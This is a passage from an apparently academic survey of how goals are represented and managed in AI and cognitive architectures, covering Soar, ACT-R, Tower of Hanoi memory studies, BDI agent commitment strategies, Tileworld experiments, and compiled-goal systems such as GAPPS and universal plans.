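The robot makes the same choice both times. The first time, it needs a subgoal to resolve the tie. By working through that subgoal, it learns to react directly, so the next time it chooses in a single decision without the subgoal.

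The task goal is still among the rule's conditions, so the rule doesn't fire if someone deletes "be in R4". If someone replaces R4 with a room next to R3, the same rule immediately favours R3. The robot therefore passes this changed-goal test without further learning, unlike the overtrained animals whose lever pressing no longer depended on the value of the food. It passes because the goal was in working memory when it learned the rule. If the goal had existed only inside a rule, as in the manual's tower program, the trace would not have included it. The learned rule would then keep favouring moves toward the old goal even after a programmer rewrote the rule that contained it.

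### When a learned rule is out of date

Suppose someone locks the door between R2 and R4. The map still shows a door there, so the learned rule fires and the robot goes to R2. It cannot get through, and its rules now propose only a move back to R1. In R1 the learned rule favours R2 again, and the robot may move back and forth between the two rooms indefinitely.

Lookahead using the same map would have led to the same mistake. Laird says a recent redesign of chunking ensures that learned rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. A rule learned from reasoning that left out locks would therefore leave them out too.

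Chunking causes a particular problem when the robot's knowledge improves. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that makes simulated moves through locked doors fail. A new lookahead could now find the longer route through R3, but lookahead begins only after an impasse. The rule the robot learned earlier prevents that impasse, so the robot never uses the new knowledge on this choice.

The robot can escape in two ways. If it removes the locked door from its map, the learned rule no longer matches, the tie returns, and the program reasons about the choice again. Alternatively, another rule can reject going to R2 while the door is locked, which overrides the preference for it. Soar can also attach a number to an operator and adjust it according to the rewards that follow, but this would not help here because Soar uses these numbers only when the other preferences leave the choice open. If the substate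 had produced a number instead of "best", chunking would have stored it as a starting value, and later failures could have lowered it.

Soar also avoids chunking when the decisions in a substate depend on numeric preferences, because the same reasoning might give a different result next time. Laird reports that, in tests, the redesigned mechanism saves far more time than it takes to build the rules.

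### The Tower of Hanoi

Soar keeps a suspended state unchanged in working memory until its impasse ends, so it never loses its place. It seems doubtful that people remember their goals this reliably. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) trace the idea to early research on how people break problems into steps. Those researchers could simplify their models by assuming that an earlier goal was always available when needed. Altmann and Trafton think later psychologists mistook this simplification for a theory of memory.

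Much of the evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and several disks of different sizes. The disks usually start in a pile on one peg, and the player must rebuild the pile on another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest of *n* disks, the player must first move the other *n* − 1 out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top. The minimum number of moves is therefore

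*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1,

which gives 15 moves for four disks and 31 for five.

The pegs are A, B and C, the disks are numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 4, and all the disks start on A. Disk 4 has to go to C, so disk 3 must go to B, so disk 2 must go to C, so disk 1 must go to B. Only disk 1 can move immediately, so the other three goals have to wait. The table shows a goal stack through the first eight moves. The last column gives the times people took at the same points in four-disk problems they solved without a wasted move.

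| Move | Goals, next one first | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to B; 2 to C; 3 to B; 4 to C | 9.7 |
| 2 | 2 to C; 3 to B; 4 to C | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 to C; 3 to B; 4 to C | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3 to B; 4 to C | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1 to A; 2 to B; 4 to C | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2 to B; 4 to C | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1 to B; 4 to C | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4 to C | 2.0 |

People pause longest where the method requires the most new goals. With disk 4 in place, they take 6.6 seconds on move 9, where they must plan for disk 3, and 5.4 seconds on move 13, where they must plan for disk 2. In a 1993 chapter, Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere took such timings as evidence that hierarchies of goals can control people's behaviour. However, they had given participants a hint to focus on placing the larger disks first, and they noted that the subgoals might simply reflect the structure of the puzzle. Their data show that people can work this way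 when an experimenter prompts them to, but don't show how people store the waiting goals.

### The cost of retrieving a goal

The 1998 version of ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that John Anderson and colleagues developed to model human thought, had a goal stack that returned every goal instantly and in perfect order. In 2001 Anderson and Scott Douglass tested this assumption with 15-move Tower of Hanoi problems. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) reports that participants slowed down when they had to retrieve a goal. The older the goal, the more they slowed down and the more likely they were to forget it. None of this would happen with a perfect stack, because finishing a subgoal leaves the next goal ready at the top however long it has waited. Anderson and Douglass reproduced the data with a model that stored goals as ordinary memories, which fade over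 time.

Altmann and Trafton's model goes further, because in it goals also compete. The most active goal in memory at any moment directs behaviour. They define a goal's activation *m* as

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*),

where *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time since it was formed. Take time in tenths of a second, about what the model allows for one retrieval. A goal that someone retrieves ten times in its first second has an activation of ln(10/√10), or about 1.15. If the person then attends to other things for nine seconds, *T* reaches 100 and the activation falls to 0, the level below which retrieval fails. A newer goal that has just received the same second of rehearsal stands at 1.15 and takes control.

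To return to the older goal, the person needs a cue that raises that goal's activation, and must have linked the two before setting the goal aside. In the Tower of Hanoi, the disks can serve as cues. Planning where disk 3 must go links that disk to its destination, so uncovering disk 3 later brings the destination to mind. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the person sometimes retrieves the wrong goal.

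Altmann and Trafton fitted a simulation of this process to the data from Anderson's group. It accounted for 99% of the variance in people's move times on four-disk problems and 95% on five-disk problems. A stack-based model fitted the times equally well, so these figures are not evidence against a stack. But to produce the long pauses, that model included a delay of 560 milliseconds per disk, estimated from the data, during which it computed nothing. In Altmann and Trafton's simulation, the pauses are the time spent rehearsing each new goal enough to retrieve it later.

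The two models differ more clearly in the errors they predict. The stack-based model solves every problem in the minimum number of moves. Altmann and Trafton ran their simulation 2,000 times, with all its settings unchanged, to predict how many moves people would need.

| | Minimum | Goal-activation model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four disks | 15 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Five disks | 31 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

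Altmann and Trafton stress that both predictions are within 10% of the observed totals. Counting only wasted moves is a stricter test. For four disks, the model predicts 2.7 wasted moves, about a third fewer than the 4.2 observed. For five disks, it predicts 19.6, compared with 22.5 observed. The model does capture the steep rise in errors on the longer problems, which a perfect stack cannot explain.

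They also disabled goal retrieval, so the simulation had to plan again from the largest misplaced disk whenever simple rules of thumb gave no answer. On four-disk problems, this made a noticeable difference only at move 5. On five-disk problems, the share of variance the simulation explained fell from 95% to 52%. Much of the puzzle can be solved without remembering goals. After someone has moved disk 1, for instance, the next sensible move is the only legal move of another disk, and people quickly learn not to undo their last move.

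### Interrupted goals

Interruptions test memory for goals in another way, because an experimenter can control how long people must wait before returning to a goal. Hodgetts and Jones used the Tower of London, a related puzzle in which people rearrange five coloured disks of equal size to match a pattern. Each test problem took at least six moves. On 8 of 25 trials, a mood checklist appeared before the fourth move and interrupted the puzzle for 6 or 18 seconds. People took longer to make the next move after an interruption, and longer still after an 18-second one. In further work, more complex interruptions also increased the delay.

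The effect of complexity favours Altmann and Trafton's model over Anderson and Douglass's. In Anderson and Douglass's model, goals fade with time but do not interfere with each other, so what a person does during the interruption should make no difference. In Altmann and Trafton's model, a more complex interrupting task brings more goals that compete with the suspended one.

In another 2006 paper, Hodgetts and Jones tested the role of cues. People resumed the puzzle faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interrupting task began, and more slowly if the visual cues changed during the interruption. Altmann and Trafton had predicted both results, since a cue works only if it is present both when the person suspends the goal and when they return to it.

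### From a goal stack to a goal buffer

ACT-R later replaced its goal stack with a goal buffer. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes buffers through which separate modules for vision, movement, memory and goals exchange information with a central set of rules. Each buffer holds one unit of knowledge at a time, which ACT-R calls a chunk (unrelated to Soar's chunking). The goal buffer tracks a person's internal state during problem solving, and the rules can read and change its contents.

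When a model turns to a subgoal, the new goal replaces the old one in the buffer. To resume the old goal, a rule must request it from long-term memory. Retrieval takes time and can fail, so the model no longer has the guarantees that the stack provided. The current goal is still explicit, in that a rule can replace it without changing anything else the model has learned.

Allowing only one goal at a time may also be too strict. Taatgen and colleagues (2015) extended PRIMs, an architecture derived from ACT-R, so that several goals with different levels of activation could operate in parallel. They used this extended version to explain why visual distraction increases as a memory task gets harder but decreases as a visual search task gets harder.

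### The case for keeping a stack

A stack is still a compact way to describe a task in which each subgoal must be finished before the goal that required it can continue. It gives the right goal at each step of the Tower of Hanoi, and a researcher can use it to study the order of someone's steps without a full theory of memory. Even Anderson and Douglass's model keeps part of the idea by giving each subgoal a pointer to its parent, so the newest goals still come first, although the model may fail to retrieve them.

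Working on the newest goal first suits some tasks better than others. In the Sussman anomaly, it wasted moves. Altmann and Trafton cite experiments by Kurt VanLehn and colleagues in which the order in which people chose goals varied greatly from person to person when the task did not require the newest first.

A program also doesn't need to forget its goals just because people do. Altmann and Trafton point out that in aviation, resuming a task at the wrong step can be fatal. A program that keeps its suspended goals intact avoids one cause of such errors, and Soar can keep them intact without finishing every subgoal it starts.

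## How belief-desire-intention agents adopt, keep and drop goals

Soar deletes a substate as soon as its impasse ends, but the programmer has to decide when the program should give up the task goal. Researchers studying belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents made this question central. Such an agent's beliefs are its stored information about the world, its desires are outcomes it has some reason to bring about, and its intentions are the goals or plans it has committed to. These words label parts of a program, and a programmer can use them without assuming that the program has a mind.

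### Bratman's theory of intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. A person's desire to play basketball this afternoon competes with other desires, such as the desire to finish some work. Once they intend to play, the matter is settled. They normally stop weighing the alternatives and start working out how to get to the court.

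In their lecture notes, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) list three roles of intentions. An intention gives the agent the problem of how to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and leads the agent to track its success and try again after a failure. Desires are not constrained in these ways. A person can want both to play and to work all afternoon, but cannot sensibly intend both.

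An agent can save time by discarding options that conflict with its existing plans before evaluating them, unless an option is important enough to trigger a preset override. Martha Pollack, Bratman and David Israel proposed a way to build this filter into a program in 1988, and Pollack tests it in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. A robot delivering a parcel would ignore a request to sort post in another building, but would still consider how to respond to a fire alarm. Filtering sometimes makes the agent miss a better option.

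Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1995) report that decision theorists and planning researchers doubted whether an agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. An agent with unlimited time could compare all its options again at every moment. The case for intentions therefore depends on how long reconsidering takes and how often it changes the decision, both of which researchers can measure.

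### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, developed a logic that states the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Its central notion is the persistent goal. For an agent *x* and an outcome *p*,

P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)).

BEL stands for belief, □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true, and BEFORE(*a*, *b*) means that *b* cannot happen until *a* has happened. In words, the agent has the goal that *p* become true later, believes that *p* is false now, and will keep the goal at least until it believes that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

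Cohen and Levesque's definition avoids a problem that the AI researcher Drew McDermott had described. A hero sees Nell tied to a railway track and forms a plan to rescue her. He trusts his plan, so he believes she will be saved. If he drops every goal he expects to come true, he drops this one and doesn't rescue her. Under the definition, he keeps the goal until he believes she is already safe.

They then define intending an action as having a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents, so a robot that intends to press a lift button does not carry out that intention by backing into the button.

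Cohen and Levesque describe this basic form of persistent goal as fanatical. If the customer cancels an order, the robot must keep trying to deliver the parcel, because it is undelivered and can still be delivered. Their more general version adds a condition *q*, the reason for having the goal, and lets the agent drop the goal when it stops believing *q*. Here *q* could be "the customer wants the parcel".

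*Intention is commitment with expectation* contrasts Cohen and Levesque's approach, which builds intention out of simpler notions, with other logics that treat it as a basic term. Rao and Georgeff took the second approach and in 1991 defined three commitment strategies.

| Strategy | The agent keeps an intention until | Behaviour of a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has achieved the goal | Keeps trying even after a fire destroys the parcel |
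| Single-minded | It believes it has achieved the goal, or no longer believes the goal possible | Gives up after the fire, but ignores a cancelled order |
| Open-minded | It believes it has achieved the goal, or the outcome is no longer among its goals | Gives up in both cases |

The open-minded robot gives up after the fire because, in Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent cannot have a goal that it believes impossible.

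### The interpreter cycle

*Planning Agents* names the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky published in 1987, as the first implemented BDI architecture. In 1996 Rao condensed the main ideas of such systems into AgentSpeak, a small programming language. These systems choose from a library of programmer-written plans, whereas STRIPS assembled new plans from actions. Each plan in the library has a trigger, a context condition that must hold before the agent uses the plan, and a body of actions and subgoals.

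The cycle runs as follows. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey, gives a similar outline.

1. The agent updates its beliefs and adds new events to a queue. An event can be a change of belief, a request from outside, or a subgoal from a plan already under way.
2. It takes one event from the queue.
3. It finds the relevant plans, whose triggers match the event.
4. It keeps the applicable ones, whose context conditions hold according to its beliefs.
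5. It chooses one of these. For an outside event, the plan starts a new intention. For a subgoal, the plan goes on top of the intention that produced the subgoal.
6. It chooses an intention and carries out the next step of its top plan.

Each intention is a stack of plans, and the agent works on the newest subgoal first, as with a goal stack. But an agent can have several intentions and alternate between them, so a robot can answer a question on its way to a delivery.

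Suppose the robot's library contains these four plans.

| Plan | Trigger | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | Deliver parcel *p* to room *r* | The robot is holding *p* | Go to *r*; put *p* down |
| Fetch | Deliver parcel *p* to room *r* | The robot is not holding *p* | Go to the mailroom; pick up *p*; go to *r*; put *p* down |
| Corridor | Go to *r* | The corridor is open | Drive along the corridor to *r* |
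| Lift | Go to *r* | The lift works | Take the lift and cross the floor above |

### A blocked route

The robot is holding parcel 7 when a request arrives to deliver it to room 12. The last column lists the plans in the intention, with the top plan first.

| Event | What the agent does | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| "Deliver parcel 7 to room 12" | Finds two relevant plans, of which only Carry is applicable | Carry |
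| Subgoal "go to room 12" | Finds that Corridor and Lift are both applicable, and chooses Corridor | Corridor; Carry |
| A locked door stops the robot | Removes Corridor, which has failed, and tries Lift for the same subgoal | Lift; Carry |
| The robot reaches room 12 | Removes Lift, which has finished | Carry |
| The robot puts the parcel down | Removes Carry, which has finished | None |

BDI systems differ in how they handle failure. The third row follows CAN, a notation that Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues designed to resemble the plan languages of existing systems (*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, 2002). In CAN, the agent keeps the applicable plans that it did not choose and tries them if the first one fails. If the lift also failed, "go to room 12" would fail, and so would Carry. The agent would then look for another way to deliver the parcel and give up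 if it found none.

It also matters when an agent tests a plan's context conditions. If a robot tests them at the start and the lift breaks down while the robot is in the corridor, it will try the lift anyway. CAN lets the programmer choose, for each condition, whether the agent tests it when the event arrives or only when it is about to try the plan.

The robot handles the locked door without search because the programmer foresaw it. Unlike STRIPS, it cannot build a third route from its basic actions if the corridor and the lift are both unusable. *Planning in BDI agents*, another survey, covers systems that call a planner to write new plans or help choose among existing ones.

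### A parcel that has already arrived

Suppose parcel 7 is in the mailroom and the robot is empty-handed. The robot adopts Fetch and sets off. While it is on its way, a colleague takes the parcel to room 12 and sends the robot a message, so the robot has the belief "parcel 7 is in room 12".

The cycle never compares this belief with the intention. The robot drives on to the mailroom and cannot pick up the parcel, so Fetch fails. Carry does not apply because the robot is not holding the parcel. The robot therefore gives up and records a failed delivery, although the parcel is where the customer wanted it.

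A procedural goal is only a call to run a suitable plan, while a declarative goal describes a state to be reached, which the agent can check against its beliefs. The robot's goal "deliver parcel 7 to room 12" is procedural because the interpreter uses it only to look up plans. The programmer reads it as a description of an outcome, but the robot would behave the same way if the programmer replaced the word "deliver" with "task 9" throughout the program. The robot can inspect its intention stack and add or remove plans, but it stores no description of the state that the whole stack is supposed to produce.

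An agent can also record a success without achieving its goal. *Planning in BDI agents* explains that programmers who use procedural goals assume an agent has achieved its goal once it has carried out the whole plan. If the robot picks up the wrong parcel and leaves it in room 12, it records a success because every step worked.

### Adding a success condition

Winikoff and colleagues propose a construct that combines both kinds of goal, Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*). Here *s* is the condition to achieve, *P* is a set of plans for achieving it, and *f* is a condition for giving up. For the parcel, *s* is "parcel 7 is in room 12", and *f* could be "the customer has cancelled the order". The agent proceeds as follows:

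1. If it believes *s*, it stops and records success. If it believes *f*, it stops and records failure.
2. Otherwise it runs a plan from *P*, and abandons the plan as soon as *s* or *f* becomes true.
3. If the plan ends while both conditions are false, the agent starts again with *P*, whether the plan succeeded or failed.

Pursuing the goal produces a sequence of states *S*₀, *S*₁, *S*₂, … that ends at the first state *S*ₙ in which *s* ∨ *f* holds. If no such state exists, the sequence never ends.

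| Situation | Goal stored only as a plan call | Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) |
|---|---|---|
| The plan ends and parcel 7 is in room 12 | Records success | Records success |
| The plan ends, but the robot has delivered the wrong parcel | Records success | Tries again |
| All the plans fail | Gives up | Tries again unless *f* is true |
| A colleague delivers the parcel first | Carries on with the plan | Stops and records success |

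Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the last situation with a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and then to a table with food on it. A person moves the chair, so the cat plans a new route via a shelf, finds food on the shelf, and eats that instead. The cat's success condition is being somewhere with food. This condition stays general while the cat acts, so the food on the shelf satisfies it. PLANEX, by contrast, narrowed "some box" to BOX1 before the robot moved.

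The condition *f* sets the commitment strategy. If *f* can never become true, the agent is blindly committed, so a robot facing a door that nobody will ever unlock keeps trying forever. If *f* is "delivery is impossible", the robot gives up once it believes this. Both *s* and *f* refer to the agent's beliefs, so even a robot with a declarative goal will drive to the mailroom if nobody tells it about the delivery.

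A programmer can get much of this without a new construct. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, show how to define several types of declarative goal with patterns of AgentSpeak plans. For the delivery robot, the programmer could add a plan that does nothing if the parcel is already in the right room, end every other plan with a test of where the parcel is, and add a rule that drops the intention when the robot learns that the parcel has arrived. The success condition is then in the plans instead of in a separate goal construct.

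Winikoff and colleagues accept that existing BDI systems could reproduce the behaviour of their goal construct by attaching conditions that must stay true while a plan runs. They still want the program to represent goals directly so that it can reason about how one goal affects another.

### Checking a new goal against the old ones

To apply Bratman's filter, an agent must detect that a new goal conflicts with those it already has. Two goals may contradict each other outright, but more often only some ways of achieving them clash. Winikoff and colleagues therefore compute two sets for each goal. The necessary subgoals arise whichever plans the agent chooses, and the possible subgoals arise under at least one choice. If an agent can use either plan *P*₁ or plan *P*₂, then

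necessary(*P*₁ or *P*₂) = necessary(*P*₁) ∩ necessary(*P*₂),

possible(*P*₁ or *P*₂) = possible(*P*₁) ∪ possible(*P*₂).

When one plan follows another, the agent takes the union in both cases.

Suppose an engineer asks the delivery robot to keep the lift free. Being in the lift is a possible subgoal of the delivery but not a necessary one, since the robot can use the corridor. It can accept both goals as long as it takes the corridor. If the corridor is closed, the robot can deliver the parcel only by using the lift, so it has to choose between the goals. If no possible subgoal of one goal conflicts with any possible subgoal of the other, the robot can pursue both without further checks for such conflicts.

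Resources need a different calculation, because the agent must add up everything each goal needs before comparing the goals. In an example from Winikoff and colleagues, an agent has 50 units of energy and a goal that needs 20. A second goal has two necessary subgoals, each of which needs 25. Either subgoal fits alongside the first goal, since 20 + 25 = 45, but the two goals together need 70, which is more than the agent has.

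One goal can make another harder or easier to achieve. Someone with a 2:30 meeting and a 4 o'clock flight may have to take a taxi to the airport instead of the cheap bus. The same meeting is easier to attend if it takes place at the airport, because the traveller is going there anyway. An agent that stores its goals only as plan calls lacks the information to compare such options unless a programmer supplies it separately.

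Winikoff and colleagues wrote a prototype CAN interpreter in the programming language Prolog, but they support their proposal with definitions and worked examples, not performance measurements. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) extends this work to maintenance goals, such as keeping a battery charged, which an agent does not drop once they are met.

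### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

A robot can check one success condition after every step with little computation. Choosing again among all its goals, and planning for the new choice, may take so long that the situation changes. Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated grid to study this trade-off, described in *Introducing the Tileworld*. An agent on the grid takes tiles to holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear. They expected the best reasoning strategy to depend largely on the environment.

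David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 with a simpler version, in which the agent scores points by reaching holes before they vanish. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied the time planning takes and the dynamism of the world, meaning how fast it changes relative to the agent. They measured

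effectiveness = points scored / points available.

Bold agents did well in slowly changing worlds, and cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed fast. All these agents had a current target, so the experiment compared policies for reconsidering a goal and did not test how an agent without one would perform.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran a similar comparison ten years later. Their world was a grid with 20 squares on each side. Each hole was worth 10 points and lasted between 240 and 960 time units, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 units. They varied dynamism from 1 to 80 and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the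 most, because it made a new plan after every move.

Pollack's results favour commitment more strongly. Her enlarged Tileworld gave the agent more to think about, because it had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to a hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate, though the difference was not significant at the slowest and fastest rates.

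The filter's advantage was largest when the world changed at an intermediate rate. Pollack explains that in a slow world, the agent usually has time to consider every option, so a filter saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more opportunities while it deliberates. In a very fast world, it completes so few tasks that missing a better one becomes a serious loss, which offsets much of the benefit of the time saved. Deliberation took time for her agents, which probably explains why she did not find the reversal that Schut and Wooldridge found when planning took no time.

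Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, which chooses between acting and reconsidering at each step. It keeps going if

distance to its target ≤ average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes since it last reconsidered.

Suppose the target is 4 squares away and the average distance is 10. With one new hole, the right-hand value is 10, so the agent keeps going. With three, the value is about 3.3, and the agent reconsiders, since one of the new holes may well be closer. This agent beat both fixed policies at every rate of change when planning took no time. When planning took four time steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge told the agent in advance how often holes appear, and that rate never changed, an advantage that a robot in an unfamiliar building would lack.

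## Systems whose goals are compiled into their reactions

In Tileworld, holes vanished while the agents were planning. In the late 1980s, several researchers tried to avoid this problem by determining an agent's responses before it started to act. They relied on compiled goals. A compiled goal is one that a designer or learning process uses to fix a system's reactions, but that is not represented separately when the system runs. Human programmers did this by hand in the program Pengi, a planner did it in universal plans, and a compiler did it in GAPPS.

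### Pengi and universal plans

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) accept that people often make plans, but argue that everyday activity depends more on deciding from moment to moment what to do. Their program plays the video game Pengo. As Spector describes the game in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both sides can kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits.

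Pengi identifies things by their relation to the penguin, such as "the bee chasing me" or "the block I could kick at it", rather than keeping a list of bees and their coordinates. Its visual system tracks a few such things with markers, which are pointers to places in the image, and a fixed circuit selects a move based on what is marked. If one bee stops chasing the penguin and another starts, the same connections respond to the new bee. The programmers wired the circuit to make the penguin survive and kill bees.

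A conventional plan is one sequence of actions. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a single structure that covers every situation, so that the behaviour of the environment determines which part the robot uses. A planner builds it in advance from descriptions of the available operators. For the blocks-world goal "A on B", a universal plan could consist of four entries, which the robot checks from the top:

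1. If A is on B, do nothing.
2. If something is on A, move the top block of that pile to the table.
3. If something is on B, move the top block of that pile to the table.
4. Otherwise, move A onto B.

Schoppers imagined a baby knocking the blocks over. If the baby puts C back on A, the second entry applies again and the robot removes C. PLANEX's kernels, by contrast, covered only the states along one plan.

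### How GAPPS turns a goal into a circuit

In *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, Kaelbling (1988) describes a compiler that she used to write navigation programs for a mobile robot. The programmer supplies a top-level goal and a set of goal-reduction rules. A rule that reduces goal *G* to goal *G*′ means that any action leading to *G*′ also leads to *G*. A goal can be to perform an action or to achieve or maintain a condition, and the programmer can combine goals with "and", "or", "not" and "if".

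One of Kaelbling's examples is the goal of being at the office of someone called Stan. Her rule for reaching any place *p* is: if the robot is not facing *p*, achieve facing *p*; otherwise, achieve having moved toward *p*. Suppose that two further rules reduce "facing *p*" to turning on the spot, and "moved toward *p*" to driving forward unless *p* is already within a set distance. The compiler then works as follows:

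1. It finds the rule that matches "be at Stan's office" and substitutes Stan's office for *p*.
2. It compiles each branch of the rule into a list of condition-action pairs. A plain motor command gives one pair, whose condition is always true.
3. To compile "if *c*, then *G*₁, else *G*₂", it adds *c* to every condition in the list for *G*₁ and "not *c*" to every condition in the list for *G*₂, and joins the lists.
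4. It builds a circuit that outputs the action belonging to the first true condition.

| Condition | Left wheel | Right wheel | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not facing Stan's office | −50 | 50 | ∅ |
| Facing it, and still too far away | 200 | 200 | ∅ |
| Facing it, and close enough | 0 | 0 | ∅ |

The symbol ∅ means that this goal does not restrict speech, so the compiler can add a goal of greeting people, and the robot will greet them as it drives. The circuit produces an output within a fixed time. A separate perception component contains all the robot's memory and determines whether each condition is true.

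No row contains the goal of being at Stan's office. Unlike the rule that Soar learned for choosing a door, the GAPPS circuit does not check what the goal is. To send the robot elsewhere, an engineer has to compile another circuit.

Kaelbling states that the compiler is correct in a limited sense. If the program consists of pairs (*c*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), then for every *i*

*c*ᵢ → (*a*ᵢ leads to *G*).

For a goal of achievement, "leads to" requires only that the action not rule out the condition eventually becoming true. A robot that drove in circles forever could meet this requirement. Kaelbling wanted a definition that required progress but found no good one for every domain, so whether the robot achieves the goal depends on the programmer's rules.

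Combining goals can also fail. To compile "have the hammer and have the saw", GAPPS pairs each row for the hammer with each row for the saw and keeps the pairs whose commands are compatible. When the tools are in different rooms, the commands conflict and the robot has no action to take. Kaelbling therefore adds a rule for this combination that makes the robot get the nearer tool first, then keep it while getting the other.

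She also gives a general version of this rule for any two goals. In the Sussman anomaly, a robot that finishes either goal first gets stuck, because the rule makes it keep that goal true. The rule can still succeed, because the circuit chooses between the goals again on every cycle. The robot could work on "A on B" until C is on the table, switch to "B on C", and then return to "A on B". The programmer has to write a test that makes it switch to "B on C" once C is on the table.

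### Brooks and Kirsh on representation

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a more general case in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He argued that a central model of the world takes time to build and goes out of date, whereas a robot can look at the world again whenever it needs to. He built robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. In one early robot, the first layer avoided obstacles, the second made the robot wander, and the third sent it toward distant places. Brooks saw no need for a component that stores goals and selects among them, because the designer builds each layer's purpose into its wiring.

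In his reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), David Kirsh agreed that a surprising amount of activity needs no reasoning, provided that the creature's perception responds to the features that matter for its task. But he denied that most intelligent human behaviour works this way. He thought that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts, and that others take less computation with them. For example, a kitchen robot with separate reactions to sugar and honey needs a new reaction for maple syrup, while a robot with a concept of sweeteners need only learn that syrup is one.

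Kirsh's argument supports stored concepts more directly than stored goals, because a robot could have the concept of a sweetener and still have its goal wired in. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) disputes the wider claim that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday human activity.

### Compiled goals on the five tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changed starting state | Pass in foreseen situations | The action depends on the present situation, not on how it arose |
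| Substituted means | Pass if the designer supplied an alternative | The circuit can fall back on a less preferred action |
| New combination of known subtasks | Fail until someone recompiles | The combined program may also need a new rule |
| Stopping when the goal is already met | Pass if the sensors can detect it | If a colleague hands the robot the saw, "has the saw" becomes true |
| Changed goal without retraining | Fail unless the goal arrives as an input | The circuit contains only reactions suited to the old goal |

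One of Kaelbling's robots shows how well compiled reactions can switch from one means to another. Its goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, to get a block into room 3, and not to bother people. It can push the block or ask a person to move it. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get into position to push it without hitting a wall. No action then satisfies all three goals, so the circuit falls back on actions that satisfy the first two, and the robot asks for help. The compiler worked out this fallback in advance, so the robot doesn't weigh its goals against each other as it acts, though it appears to.

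The changed-goal test is harder. The robot built to visit Stan would keep going to his office after its owner had lost interest in him, much as an overtrained rat may keep pressing for a food it no longer wants. To solve this, Kaelbling compiles in a standing goal of following orders. When the perception component registers a command to move, the circuit reads the destination from the command and sends the robot there.

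A pending command counts as an explicit goal because a user can replace "room 12" with "room 14" without altering the circuit. The goal of obeying commands and the kinds of command the robot can interpret are compiled into the circuit. GAPPS therefore passes the test for those commands, but it does so by storing a goal at run time.

### The size objection

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that a complete set of reactions would usually be too large to build. An agent with *n* independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. With 20 sensors, a table for one goal needs 1,048,576 entries. Allowing the goal to vary makes this worse. If a goal fixes any 3 of the 20 features, the number of possible goals is

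C(20, 3) × 2³ = 1,140 × 8 = 9,120,

and a table for all of them needs about 9.6 billion entries.

A circuit can be smaller than a table, so Ginsberg counted circuits as well. With *a* possible actions that the agent can switch on or off, the number of different universal plans is (2ᵃ) raised to the power 2ⁿ. A circuit of *g* two-input gates has 16 options for the type of each gate and *g* + *n* possible sources for each connection, which gives at most

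16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits.

There are therefore far too few small circuits to cover all the plans. For 20 sensors and a single action, the number of circuits equals the number of plans at about 31,000 gates, so most plans need at least roughly that many. Ginsberg's "order of 2ⁿ" overstates this bound, since 2²⁰ is about a million, but the bound still nearly doubles with each added sensor.

Ginsberg also doubted that real tasks would be among the easy exceptions. A person who keeps losing a block to Schoppers's baby might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it is. He had no objection to preparing for all reasonably likely situations, or to using ready-made reactions in a video game. But he thought an agent that has to cope with other situations must be able to reason when they arise. One table entry could be "call the planner",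 and Kaelbling's design already allows for this. If the perception component has produced a plan, the circuit carries out its first step.

### How structure makes reactions smaller

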